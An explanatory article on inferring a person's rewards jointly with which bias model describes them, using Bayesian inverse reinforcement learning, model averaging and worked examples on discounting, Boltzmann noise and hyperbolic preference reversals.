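# Joint Bayesian inference over rewards and a library of human bias models

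## Inferring what people want from what they do

Joint Bayesian inference over rewards and a library of human bias models is a method for estimating what a person values from a record of their choices. An observer, usually a computer program, starts with several candidate models of how people turn wants into actions, some nearly rational and some biased in particular ways. It then uses the choices to infer both what the person wants and which model fits the person. The method grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. Its models of bias come from psychology and economics.

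Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring aims from behaviour to 1964, when Kalman asked whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the costs it minimises. Economists took up a similar problem in the 1970s, hoping to recover utility functions from observed decisions. They wanted more than a description of habits, because habits predict behaviour only when circumstances stay similar, while knowing a person's aims also helps to predict what the person will do when the options are new.

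### Choices that unfold over time

Researchers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state after taking an action in the current one. A reward function R(s, a) gives a number for how much the person values taking action a in state s. The person acts according to a policy, which specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

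For example, a person might be either rested or tired each day, and choose each night between going to bed early and staying up to watch a film. Going to bed early leaves them rested the next day and watching a film leaves them tired, regardless of how they felt the day before. Being rested is worth 2 a day to them, and a film is worth 1.

| Today | Evening | Tomorrow | Reward R | Action value Q |
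|---|---|---|---|---|
| rested | early night | rested | 2 | 20 |
| rested | film | tired | 3 | 19.2 |
| tired | early night | rested | 0 | 18 |
| tired | film | tired | 1 | 17.2 |

The last column depends on discounting. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that lies t days ahead by γ to the power t, and here γ is 0.9. The action value Q is the reward for an action plus the discounted value of everything after it, provided the person chooses as well as possible from then on:

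Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the best Q in the next state)

A rested person who always goes to bed early gets a reward of 2 a day forever, which is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. Watching a film tonight gives 3 but leaves the person tired tomorrow. Being tired is worth 18, so the film's Q is 3 + 0.9 × 18 = 19.2. Going to bed early is better by 0.8 whether the person is rested or tired. With heavier discounting, at γ = 0.4, being rested tomorrow is worth only 0.8 tonight, while the film adds 1 over an early night, so the best policy is to watch a film every evening.

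### From behaviour back to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning computes a good policy from a reward, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward from behaviour. In 1998 Russell defined the task as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of what the agent does in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it perceives, and a model of the environment. Two years later, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

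Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link the planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality and bias. Ng and Russell assumed a perfect planner, which always picks an action with the highest Q-value.

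Bayesian IRL relaxes the demand for a single answer and for a faultless person. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), introduced it with a small decision problem in which one action leads at random to any of three states. A high reward in any one of the three would explain why an expert keeps taking that action, so they proposed to compute a probability for every candidate reward. By Bayes' theorem, for a record of choices D,

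P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the prior, the observer's belief about the reward before seeing any behaviour. It can be flat between two limits, or peak at zero if most states probably carry no reward. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability of the recorded choices if R were the true reward. Calculating it requires the planner. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert tries to maximise reward and follows the same policy throughout, so the likelihood of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices.

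For a single choice they use a formula borrowed from statistical physics, and a person who follows it is called Boltzmann-rational:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over every action a′ open to the person in state s. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, regardless of value, and as β goes to infinity the person takes the best action every time. In between, mistakes that lose little value are more common than those that lose a lot. In the example, where the early night is better by 0.8, the person goes to bed early on 69 per cent of evenings at β = 1 and on 98 per cent at β = 5. The formula is still the usual choice. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) builds a much larger system around the same likelihood, which it calls the standard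 model.

Suppose the observer considers only two possible rewards, one in which the film is worth 1, as above, and one in which it is worth 2.6, or 0.8 more than the early night. The observer initially considers them equally likely, then sees the person choose seven films and three early nights over ten evenings. With β = 1, each film multiplies the odds in favour of the second reward by about 2.2, and each early night divides them by the same factor, so the final odds are about 25 to 1. With β = 0.1, the same choices give odds of only 1.4 to 1, because an observer who expects that many mistakes learns little from any one choice.

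### Random error and systematic error

Boltzmann rationality allows for only one kind of error. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit, and regrets each cigarette. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that smoking has a high reward for this person. The resulting model can correctly predict the person's behaviour for years while being wrong about their values.

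Under Boltzmann choice, a better action is never less likely than a worse one, so the observer must conclude that the person prefers whatever they do most of the time. Lowering β moves the predicted choices closer to a coin toss, but the model never predicts that a person who would rather abstain will smoke on most days, whatever the value of β.

Whether this matters depends on what the inference is for. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a designer only wants a machine to imitate a demonstrator, the inferred reward doesn't have to match the demonstrator's intentions, as long as it helps the imitation. A mismatch is a problem when the goal is to learn those intentions. For example, a program that acted on the smoker's inferred reward would make cigarettes easier to get.

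Random errors tend to cancel, so a longer record brings the observer closer to the truth, but systematic errors push the same way each time, so more data can strengthen a wrong conclusion. Suppose the film-watcher values rest more but gives in on seven evenings out of ten. After ten evenings, the observer's odds are 25 to 1 in favor of the wrong reward. After a hundred evenings at the same rate, they are roughly 80 trillion to 1.

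Human error is often systematic. Evans and colleagues list lasting false beliefs, poor planning, inconsistency over time, and sensitivity to how a choice is framed. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) review the psychological work, led by Kahneman and Tversky from the 1970s on, that documented how people's decisions violate the axioms of rational choice. They add that econometrics and systems that interact with people still commonly assume that people are rational with some randomness.

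Boltzmann rationality has survived for a reason besides convenience. A theory of rational choice predicts behavior in any new situation once the observer knows the utilities, whereas a catalogue of biases, Ho and Griffiths note, does not reveal which of them will dominate in a setting that nobody has studied. Boltzmann rationality also tolerates some imperfection. Ramachandran and Amir's method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's in experiments where the simulated experts were a learner stopped short of the best policy and an agent that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. But that agent's horizon was only slightly too short, and the experiment provides no evidence about a person who reliably acts against a settled preference.

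### Ambiguity that remains when the person is rational

Even if the observer has the right planner and can watch for as long as it likes, it cannot identify a single reward function from the behaviour.

Different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, and this is clearest when the person is perfectly rational. In the example, the early night is the best choice for anyone who values the film below 1.8, including people who dislike films and give it a negative value, so all of them behave identically. Cao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme, if the reward is the same everywhere, every action is optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour.

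Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding 5 to every reward in the table raises every Q by 50 and changes no comparison between actions. Multiplying every reward by 2 also leaves the best policy unchanged, but it does change how a Boltzmann-rational person behaves. With β held at 1, doubling the rewards raises the share of early nights from 69 to 83 per cent, because choosing the film now gives up more reward. Doubling β would have the same effect, so an observer who does not know β can learn only the product of β and the scale of the reward.

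Other changes to the reward alter its meaning without altering behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which changes these are for several planners. The most important is potential shaping, which Ng and co-workers described in 1999. It takes any function Φ of the state and replaces the reward by

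R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(s)

If Φ is 2 for rested and 0 for tired, the new reward is 1.8 for an early night and 1 for a film, whether the person is rested or tired. The early night is still worth 0.8 more than the film, so every choice keeps its old probability. But the original reward describes someone who values being rested, while the new one describes someone who likes going to bed early and does not care about being rested.

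Cao and colleagues explain the size of this gap by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent probabilities, since the probabilities in each state must add up to one, so n numbers remain undetermined, one per state. The example has four rewards and two independent probabilities, which leaves two numbers that cannot be learned from watching the person. Their proof concerns a variant of Boltzmann rationality in which the person also values randomness for its own sake, but Skalse and colleagues show that both planners leave the same ambiguity.

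While the environment stays the same, this ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants to act well by the inferred reward, because all the candidates recommend the same actions. Skalse and Abate show that this guarantee fails when the reward is moved to a new environment. If noisy neighbours move in and an early night no longer leaves the person rested, someone who values rest will watch the film, but someone who likes going to bed early will still do so.

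A change of this kind is also informative because it separates two rewards that looked alike before. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), distinguish representational ambiguity, which they regard as superficial, from experimental ambiguity, which further observation can remove. Rescaling and added constants are representational. Amin and Singh give an algorithm for an observer who can choose any environments in which to watch the agent. It recovers a reward over d states to within an error ε, using a number of environments that grows only with log(d/ε). Cao and colleagues find that two environments can suffice to recover the reward up to a constant if their transitions differ enough. An observer with only one environment can recover less, so *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies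 how well data can recover one representative reward, chosen by a least-squares rule.

### The human model as an unknown

These results all assume that the planner is known. Without that assumption, there is also ambiguity between reward and bias, which new environments may not remove. In the film example, a person who values a film at 1 and discounts at γ = 0.1 watches films exactly as often as a person who values a film at 2.6 and discounts at γ = 0.9. If an observer fixes γ in advance, that choice determines which of the two values it infers.

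Armstrong and Mindermann put the general point as an equation. The probability of a policy π given a reward R is a sum over planners p:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Computing the left-hand side requires P(p), a prior over planners. Standard Bayesian IRL implicitly gives all the probability to a single planner with a single β. Ramachandran and Amir acknowledge in a footnote that the probabilities also depend on this parameter, but say they hold it fixed for simplicity.

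The alternative is to spread the prior over several planners. Some evidence suggests that one theory of choice is not enough even for prediction. Ho and Griffiths report that, on more than 10,000 pairs of gambles, a mixture of classic theories predicted people's choices as well as an unconstrained neural network did, and needed far less data to reach high accuracy. That finding is about what people choose, and the smoker example is a reason not to infer their values directly from their choices. Evans and colleagues applied the idea to inferring values. Their observer has a prior over the person's utilities, beliefs, noise level and manner of discounting, and updates all of them on the same sequence of actions.

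## One posterior over the reward and the kind of bias

The observer has three unknowns: the reward function R, the bias model m that describes the person, and the parameters φ of that bias model. For a record of behaviour D, Bayes' theorem gives them a joint posterior:

P(R, m, φ | D) ∝ P(D | R, m, φ) × P(R | m) × P(φ | m) × P(m)

P(m) is the prior probability of each bias model, and these probabilities add up to one over the library.

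P(φ | m) is the prior on the parameters φ, whose meaning depends on the model m. For a Boltzmann-rational person, φ is just β. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, so φ also includes the discount strength k. For someone who is mistaken about the world, φ might be a probability distribution over the ways the world could be. *What are biases anyway* points out that "bias" covers very different types of mathematical objects.

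P(R | m) is the prior on the reward. Observers usually make it the same for every m, so learning how a person errs does not by itself change their beliefs about what the person values. Evans and colleagues go further and use independent, flat priors within fixed limits for every component of their model. Independence is convenient but not always plausible, since people who give in easily to drink may also like drink more than average. The formula allows the reward to depend on the bias model. If the reward also depends on the strength of the bias, a single prior P(R, φ | m) has to replace P(R | m) × P(φ | m).

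The likelihood, P(D | R, m, φ), is the only factor that involves the behaviour. To compute it, the observer runs planner m with parameters φ on reward R and multiplies the probabilities that the resulting policy gives to the recorded choices. A deterministic planner would give probability zero to any record containing even one choice it would not make, so Evans and colleagues add Boltzmann noise to their biased agents as well.

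### An evening that ends in a bar

Suppose a student packs some books, sets out for the library, and ends up in a bar on the way. The student prefers either studying or the bar, and the observer considers these equally likely beforehand. The observer's library of bias models has two members, a Boltzmann-rational person and a naive hyperbolic discounter. The naive discounter can prefer studying from a distance, then prefer the bar when it is a few steps away, without having seen this coming. (The story is a simplified version of a restaurant problem in Evans and colleagues.)

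The likelihoods below are invented, and each one already averages over φ. The observer gives the hyperbolic model a prior probability of 0.1.

| Bias model | Preference | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | bar | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.42 |
| Boltzmann | study | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.0090 | 0.17 |
| naive hyperbolic | bar | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
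| naive hyperbolic | study | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.0200 | 0.37 |

Three of the four likelihoods are low. A student who wanted the bar all along would seldom pack books and head for the library, and a Boltzmann-rational student who wanted to study would seldom stop at the bar. The fourth likelihood is higher, because a naive discounter who prefers studying would often set out for the library and then stop at the bar.

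Adding the two "study" rows gives a probability of 0.54 that the student prefers studying, and adding the two hyperbolic rows gives a probability of 0.42 that the student is a naive discounter. Neither total shows that the probability of preferring study depends on the bias. It is 0.89 if the student is a discounter but only 0.29 if they are Boltzmann-rational. Reward and bias were independent in the prior, but observing a single evening made them dependent, so any later evidence about the student's self-control will also change the observer's view of what the student wants.

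### Model weights and averaging

With more than a few hypotheses it helps to split the calculation into two levels. The observer first works within each bias model, then compares the models. The comparison uses the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model gives to the record once the observer has averaged over everything the model leaves open:

P(D | m) = Σ ∫ P(D | R, m, φ) × P(R | m) × P(φ | m) dφ

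The sum runs over the candidate rewards. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam’s Razor*, calls this quantity the evidence and points out that it is the normalising constant people usually ignore when fitting a single model. For the student, the Boltzmann model has a marginal likelihood of (0.05 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.035, and the hyperbolic model has (0.05 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.225.

The model weight is the posterior probability of a bias model:

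P(m | D) = P(D | m) × P(m) / Σ P(D | m′) × P(m′)

For two models, the posterior odds are the prior odds times the ratio of the marginal likelihoods, called the Bayes factor. Here the Bayes factor is 0.225 / 0.035, or about 6.4, in favour of the hyperbolic model. The prior odds were 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are about 0.71 to 1, which gives the hyperbolic model a weight of 0.42, as before.

The posterior on the reward is then a weighted mixture of the answers from the separate models:

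P(R | D) = Σ P(R | D, m) × P(m | D)

For "study" this is 0.89 × 0.42 + 0.29 × 0.58, or 0.54, as before. This procedure is Bayesian model averaging.

A common alternative is to pick the model with the highest weight and discard the rest. In the example, the observer would keep the Boltzmann model and assign a probability of 0.71 to the student preferring the bar, even though the full calculation slightly favours studying. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, in *Bayesian model averaging*, warn that analysts who select a model and then proceed as if it had generated the data end up over-confident. The choice of model matters more when the models disagree more. Steel (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, describes work by Durlauf and co-workers on whether capital punishment deters murder, in which estimates from only 20 models ranged from about 64 lives lost to about 21 lives saved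 per execution.

Steel's condition on the mixture formula is that the quantity being averaged must mean the same thing in every model. "Prefers studying to the bar" meets this condition, but a raw reward number may not. Behaviour cannot separate β from the scale of the reward, so a reward of 3 may represent different strengths of desire in different models. Evans and colleagues also give each restaurant an immediate utility and a delayed one, because temptation depends on the difference. A simpler model might have only one number per restaurant, so the observer would need a rule for adding up the two utilities before averaging across the models.

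### How repeated evenings change the answer

The posterior after one evening depends heavily on the prior. The table shows how it changes with other priors on the hyperbolic model, and when the student repeats the episode.

| Prior on hyperbolic model | Evenings seen | Weight of hyperbolic model | Probability that study is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
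| 0.01 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

An observer who starts out 99 per cent sure that the student is Boltzmann-rational changes their mind after three evenings. The two leading hypotheses are a Boltzmann-rational student who prefers the bar and a naive discounter who prefers studying. The odds for the discounter start at 1 to 99, and each evening multiplies them by 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, so after three evenings they are 512 to 99.

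The prior's influence fades here because the two hypotheses predict different behaviour. If they gave the same probability to everything the observer could see, each evening would multiply the odds by 1, and the odds would stay at 1 to 99.

For an observer whose library contains only the Boltzmann model, the probability that the student prefers studying falls from 0.29 after one evening to 0.14 after two and 0.06 after three. The same evidence moves the two observers' estimates in opposite directions, although their libraries differ only by one model with a prior probability of 1 per cent.

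The Bayes factor also grows by a larger multiple on the second evening than on the first. It is 6.4 after one evening and 56 after two, more than 6.4 squared, which is 41. MacKay shows that the log marginal likelihood is a running total of how well a model predicted each new observation, given the ones before it. After the first evening, the hyperbolic model already gives more weight to the reward under which the student prefers studying, so it gives the second evening's behaviour a probability of 0.36, up from 0.225. The Boltzmann model's probability rises only from 0.035 to 0.041, because neither of its two rewards predicts the behaviour well.

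### Why a flexible model loses probability

A bias model with enough parameters can fit almost any behaviour, but the most elaborate model in the library won't always have the highest posterior probability. A model's probabilities for all possible records of behaviour must add up to one, so a model that allows for many records can assign only a little probability to each.

The person in the earlier example watched films on seven evenings out of ten. One model fixes everything in advance: films are worth 2.6, β is 1, and the person picks a film 69 per cent of the time. This model gives a 27 per cent chance of seeing exactly seven films. A second model, invented for comparison, has a bias parameter that can produce any share of films from none to all, with every share equally likely beforehand. It can match the observed share perfectly, but it gives each possible count from zero to ten the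 same probability, 1 in 11, so seven films gets only 9 per cent. The Bayes factor therefore favours the first model by about 3 to 1.

If the person had watched two films, the rigid model would have given that outcome a probability of about 0.2 per cent and the flexible model 9 per cent, a ratio of 50 to 1 in favour of the flexible model. A model that makes a narrow prediction gains much less support when the prediction is right than it loses when it is wrong. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) makes the same point with three schematic models. The specific model whose predictions match the data beats both a flexible model and a specific model that predicted something else.

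MacKay gives an approximation that shows where the loss comes from. When the data pin down a parameter to a single peak,

marginal likelihood ≈ best-fit likelihood × (width of the posterior / width of the prior)

He calls the fraction the Occam factor. In the film example it is about one third, because ten evenings rule out roughly two thirds of the shares the flexible model allowed. The factor can be much smaller. MacKay compares two rules that both reproduce the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One adds a fixed whole number each time, and the other applies a cubic formula with three fractions as coefficients. Under flat priors on the numbers involved, the data favour the simple rule by about forty million to one.

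Each bias model in the library needs a prior on φ that integrates to one. A flat prior on the discount strength k from zero to infinity does not, and MacKay warns that the marginal likelihood is then meaningless. Even with finite limits, the width of the prior matters. If the record already confines k to a small part of the range 0–4, widening a flat prior from 0–4 to 0–8 halves the marginal likelihood, although the fit is no worse. Whether a prior is flat also depends on how the observer parameterizes the model. A prior that is flat in k is not flat in 1/k, the delay at which a reward loses half its value. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes more generally that how simple a hypothesis looks depends on the language that represents it.

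The marginal likelihood may also be the wrong score for some purposes. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) shows that it can prefer a model that generalises worse. The marginal likelihood measures how well a model predicts the record starting from its prior alone, whereas an observer who wants to help someone next month needs a model that predicts well after learning from this month's record. A hyperbolic model with a very vague prior on k could lose posterior weight because of poor early predictions and still predict better later.

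### Types, parameters and nested models

Some differences between people are differences of kind. In the model of Evans and colleagues, for example, a hyperbolic discounter either foresees their own changes of mind or is naive and doesn't. A discrete variable represents whether the agent discounts and whether it is naive, while discount strength and noise are continuous. The observer sums over the discrete variable and integrates over the continuous ones. Steel remarks that averaging over a continuous family of models is just the ordinary Bayesian treatment of an unknown parameter.

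*Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) covers a case with only discrete types. Brooks and Szafir asked 102 people online to steer a character across a grid, past a virtual robot, to one of three goals. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed place, or chased the participant, and the participants knew which. An observer who sees only the movements must consider twelve combinations of goal and belief about the robot. Brooks and Szafir compute the joint posterior over these combinations and sum over the four beliefs to get the probability of each goal. They found that the movements carried information about what people believed about the robot, though the inference could be noisy.

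Treating every bias as a matter of degree, with a single number for rationality instead of separate types, can account for some biases but not others. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tries this with simulated people, some myopic and some over-optimistic, keeping the Boltzmann model and fitting β before inferring the reward. The fitted β was much the same across reward functions for myopic people but varied more for optimistic people, so for them a β learned in one task is a less reliable guide to the next.

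Models can also overlap. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0 doesn't discount at all, so the plain Boltzmann-rational model is a special case of the hyperbolic one. A continuous prior on k gives zero probability to k being exactly 0, so an observer who thinks that some people really don't discount should include the plain model separately, with its own P(m).

*Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) derives a rule for comparing nested models that requires fitting only the larger one. The Bayes factor for the smaller model is the larger model's posterior density at the restricted value divided by its prior density there. For example, if the prior on k is flat from 0 to 4, its density is 0.25. If the posterior density at zero is 0.05, the Bayes factor is 0.2, or 5 to 1 in favour of discounting. The rule requires both models to have matching priors on everything else, including the reward.

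This shortcut doesn't work for models that aren't nested. No value of k turns a hyperbolic discounter into someone who wrongly believes that the library is closed, so the observer has to compute a marginal likelihood for each model. Near-duplicate models can also skew the prior. If the library holds two almost identical hyperbolic models and the Boltzmann one, and the observer gives all three equal probability, hyperbolic discounting gets a prior probability of two thirds instead of one half. In the bar example, the probability that the student prefers studying is then 0.85 after one evening instead of 0.81, even though the evidence is the same.

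### One person or many

The joint posterior above assumes that one bias model describes the person throughout, and the figure of 0.84 after three evenings depends on this. Suppose instead that the student's preference is stable, but each evening they have an independent 1 per cent chance of acting as a naive discounter. Each episode then has a probability of 0.0238 if they prefer studying and 0.05 if they prefer the bar. After three evenings, the probability that they prefer studying is 0.10. The likelihoods and the 1 per cent are unchanged, but the conclusion is reversed because three lapses are no longer evidence of one lasting trait.

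Records from many people raise a related problem, which Steel calls heterogeneity uncertainty: whether the same model is appropriate for all the observations. If an observer pools a thousand students and infers a single m, the model weight will tend to settle near 0 or 1, and everyone will get the same diagnosis. The usual remedy is a hierarchical model, in which each person has their own reward and bias type, and an unknown share w(m) of the population has type m. The probability of person i's record is then

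P(Dᵢ | w) = Σ w(m) × P(Dᵢ | m)

and the observer infers the shares along with everything else.

A share and a model weight can have the same value but mean different things. A weight of 0.8 means the observer is 80 per cent sure this student is a discounter, and with enough informative evenings the weight will move towards 0 or 1. A share of 0.8 means four in five students are discounters, and watching more students only makes the estimate of that share more precise.

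The shares also provide a prior for the next person. If earlier records suggest that one student in ten is a naive discounter, an observer can start with a probability of 0.1 that a new student is one. After one evening that ends in the bar, that probability rises to 0.42, and the probability that the student prefers studying is 0.54. The observer has to approximate the marginal likelihood of such a hierarchical model numerically because, as *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* points out, it cannot be worked out by hand.

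## Five models of human choice and the behaviour each predicts

The student example used invented likelihoods. To calculate real ones, the observer needs an exact planner for every entry in the library. Each planner should predict some behaviour that the others don't. The five described here cover noisy choice, short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting, false belief and attitudes to risk.

### Where a bias enters the Bellman equation

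A rational person's values satisfy the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a state as the most discounted reward the person can expect from there on:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability for each. The reward r may depend on the next state as well as the action. For a given action, the sum is the action value Q from the film example, and V is the highest Q in the state. A computer can solve the equation by setting every V to zero and repeatedly recalculating the right-hand side until the values stop changing.

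Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, classify biases by the part of this equation they alter.

| Part of the equation | What changes | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| max over actions | the person sometimes picks a worse action | Boltzmann noise |
| P, the transition probabilities | the person has the chances wrong | optimism, pessimism, illusion of control |
| r, the reward | gains and losses feel larger or smaller than they are | loss aversion |
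| the sum of present and future reward | only the most intense moment counts | neglect of duration |
| γ, the discounting | later rewards get too little weight | myopia, hyperbolic discounting |

They used this scheme to simulate people, so their parameter values are settings for a simulation, not estimates of how biased anyone is.

### Boltzmann rationality and similar options

The Boltzmann formula weights each action by exp(βQ), but it doesn't specify whether Q is calculated as if the person will make no more mistakes or with allowance for their future slips. If a short cut runs along a narrow path beside a drop, a person who ignores their own slips takes it and sometimes falls, while one who allows for them goes the long way round. Chan and colleagues model the more cautious planner by replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation with an average of the action values, weighted by how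 often the person would choose each action.

β has no natural range, because its effect depends on the units of reward. An observer can set a sensible range by asking how often people make mistakes of a known size.

A Boltzmann-rational person's chance of making an error depends only on how much value the error would lose, not on whether a reward is near or far. In a short record of choices, Boltzmann noise is easy to confuse with naive hyperbolic discounting, because a single abandoned plan could be a random error or part of a systematic pattern.

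The model has a known fault when several options are nearly the same. Suppose there are two equally good routes to a goal, one on the left and one on the right. Applied to whole routes, the formula gives each a probability of 0.5. If two more routes are added on the right that barely differ from the existing one, all four get 0.25. The predicted share of people going left has halved, although little has changed for a person deciding between left and right. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the fault to Luce's axiom of choice, which economists and psychologists designed for distinct options. But a robot arm or a pedestrian can move in a continuum of ways, so every possible movement has close neighbours.

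Their alternative, called LESS, divides each route's weight by the amount of similar competition:

p(route) ∝ exp(reward of the route) / (total similarity of all routes to this one)

An experiment compared LESS with Boltzmann rationality by asking people recruited online to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. In the first group, which had one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. A separate group of 37 had three similar paths on the right, and 41 per cent of them went left. Boltzmann rationality predicted 23 per cent and LESS predicted 47.5 per cent. The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction, though 37 people are too few to show that LESS is exactly right. An observer who applied the Boltzmann formula to the second group, with β = 1, would conclude that the left path was worth about 0.7 more than each path on the right,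 even though the first group had slightly preferred the right.

The fault is less severe if the observer applies the formula one step at a time, using the maximum in the Bellman equation. If all the right-hand routes begin with the same step, the probability of going right at the first choice stays at 0.5 however many routes there are. But the problem returns when a single state has many similar actions, such as when a driver can turn the wheel to a hundred slightly different angles.

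### A short horizon and a low discount factor

A myopic person plans only h steps ahead. The planner models this by starting with V = 0 and applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation h times, instead of continuing until the values converge. With h = 1, only the immediate reward counts. Chan and colleagues also model myopia as a low γ, and the two versions are easy to confuse because the person neglects the future in both.

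A discounter with γ = 0.5 halves the value of a reward for each step of delay, so even distant rewards keep some value. A person with a short horizon of h = 3 and no discounting counts rewards up to two steps away in full and ignores later ones. Suppose each can have a reward of 1 now or 1.2 in two steps. The person with the short horizon waits, but the discounter takes the 1 now because the later reward is worth only 0.3 to them. If the later reward is instead four steps away, the discounter will wait for anything above 16, but the person with the short horizon won't wait for any amount.

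A short horizon can also make a person change their mind. With h = 3, a person choosing between a reward of 1 in two steps and a reward of 5 in three steps picks the 1, because the 5 is beyond the horizon. One step later, both rewards are within the horizon, so the person prefers the 5. A hyperbolic discounter changes their mind in the opposite direction, towards the smaller, earlier reward.

These differences do not appear in every environment. In the film example, tonight's choice affects only tomorrow, so a horizon of 2 leads to the same behaviour as a horizon of 200, while a horizon of 1 favours films.

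A plausible range for h depends on how long a step lasts. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, modelled 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The models used horizons of 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for the crossing and 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for the highway. The team chose these values in advance, so the study doesn't establish how far ahead drivers can look.

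They also let the horizon change with the situation, because earlier experiments had found that time pressure makes people plan less far ahead and that a large loss can stop them considering what lies beyond it. Their model predicted the next action correctly 65 per cent of the time at the crossing and 72 per cent on the highway, compared with 55 and 63 per cent for a standard method with an unlimited horizon. Their planner adds a learned estimate of what states beyond the horizon are worth, so it represents a milder form of myopia than a planner that ignores those states.

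### Hyperbolic discounting, naive and sophisticated

With the hyperbolic factor of 1 / (1 + kd), a person's preferences can reverse as a reward gets closer. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. With k = 1 per day, tomorrow's $110 is worth $55 today, while the $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and the $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23. On day 30, the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, so the person takes the $100.

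An exponential discounter never reverses its preferences in this way, because each extra day of waiting reduces the reward's value by the same proportion, however far off the reward is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out that exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out such reversals.

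An observer can infer k from when the preference reverses. For these two amounts, it switches when the $100 is 10 − 1/k days away, which is nine days for k = 1 and five days for k = 0.2. If k is below 0.1, the person always waits for the $110. An observer can also judge a range for k by the trades it implies. At k = 1 per day, the person values $100 now as highly as $200 tomorrow, which is extremely impatient. At k = 0.01, a reward loses half its value after 100 days.

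The discount curve does not settle what the person does, because it leaves open how they predict their own later choices. Evans and colleagues define the expected utility of an action, seen from d steps away, as

EU(s, a, d) = R(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here a′ is the next action the person expects to take. A naive person expects their later self to keep today's perspective, so they predict a′ using a delay of d + 1. A sophisticated person knows that their later self will treat the moment of that action as the present, so they predict a′ using a delay of 0. When either person acts, d is 0.

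Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym, with k = 1. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a reward of 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining seems worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

| Person | Joins the gym | Exercises |
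|---|---|---|
| naive | yes | no |
| sophisticated | no | no |
| resolute | yes | yes |

A resolute person, whom Skalse and Abate add as a further possibility, sticks to the preferences they had at the start.

Paying for a plan and then abandoning it is therefore a sign of naivety. Sophisticated people avoid temptation. In Evans and colleagues' restaurant problem, a naive diner who prefers a vegetarian café takes the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A sophisticated diner takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If no such route exists, the sophisticated diner either goes straight to a nearer doughnut shop or correctly predicts that they will resist.

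Sophistication is harder to detect than naivety because sophisticated behaviour often has a simpler explanation. Someone who stays away from the gym may just get little out of exercise, and someone who takes the longer route may just enjoy walking.

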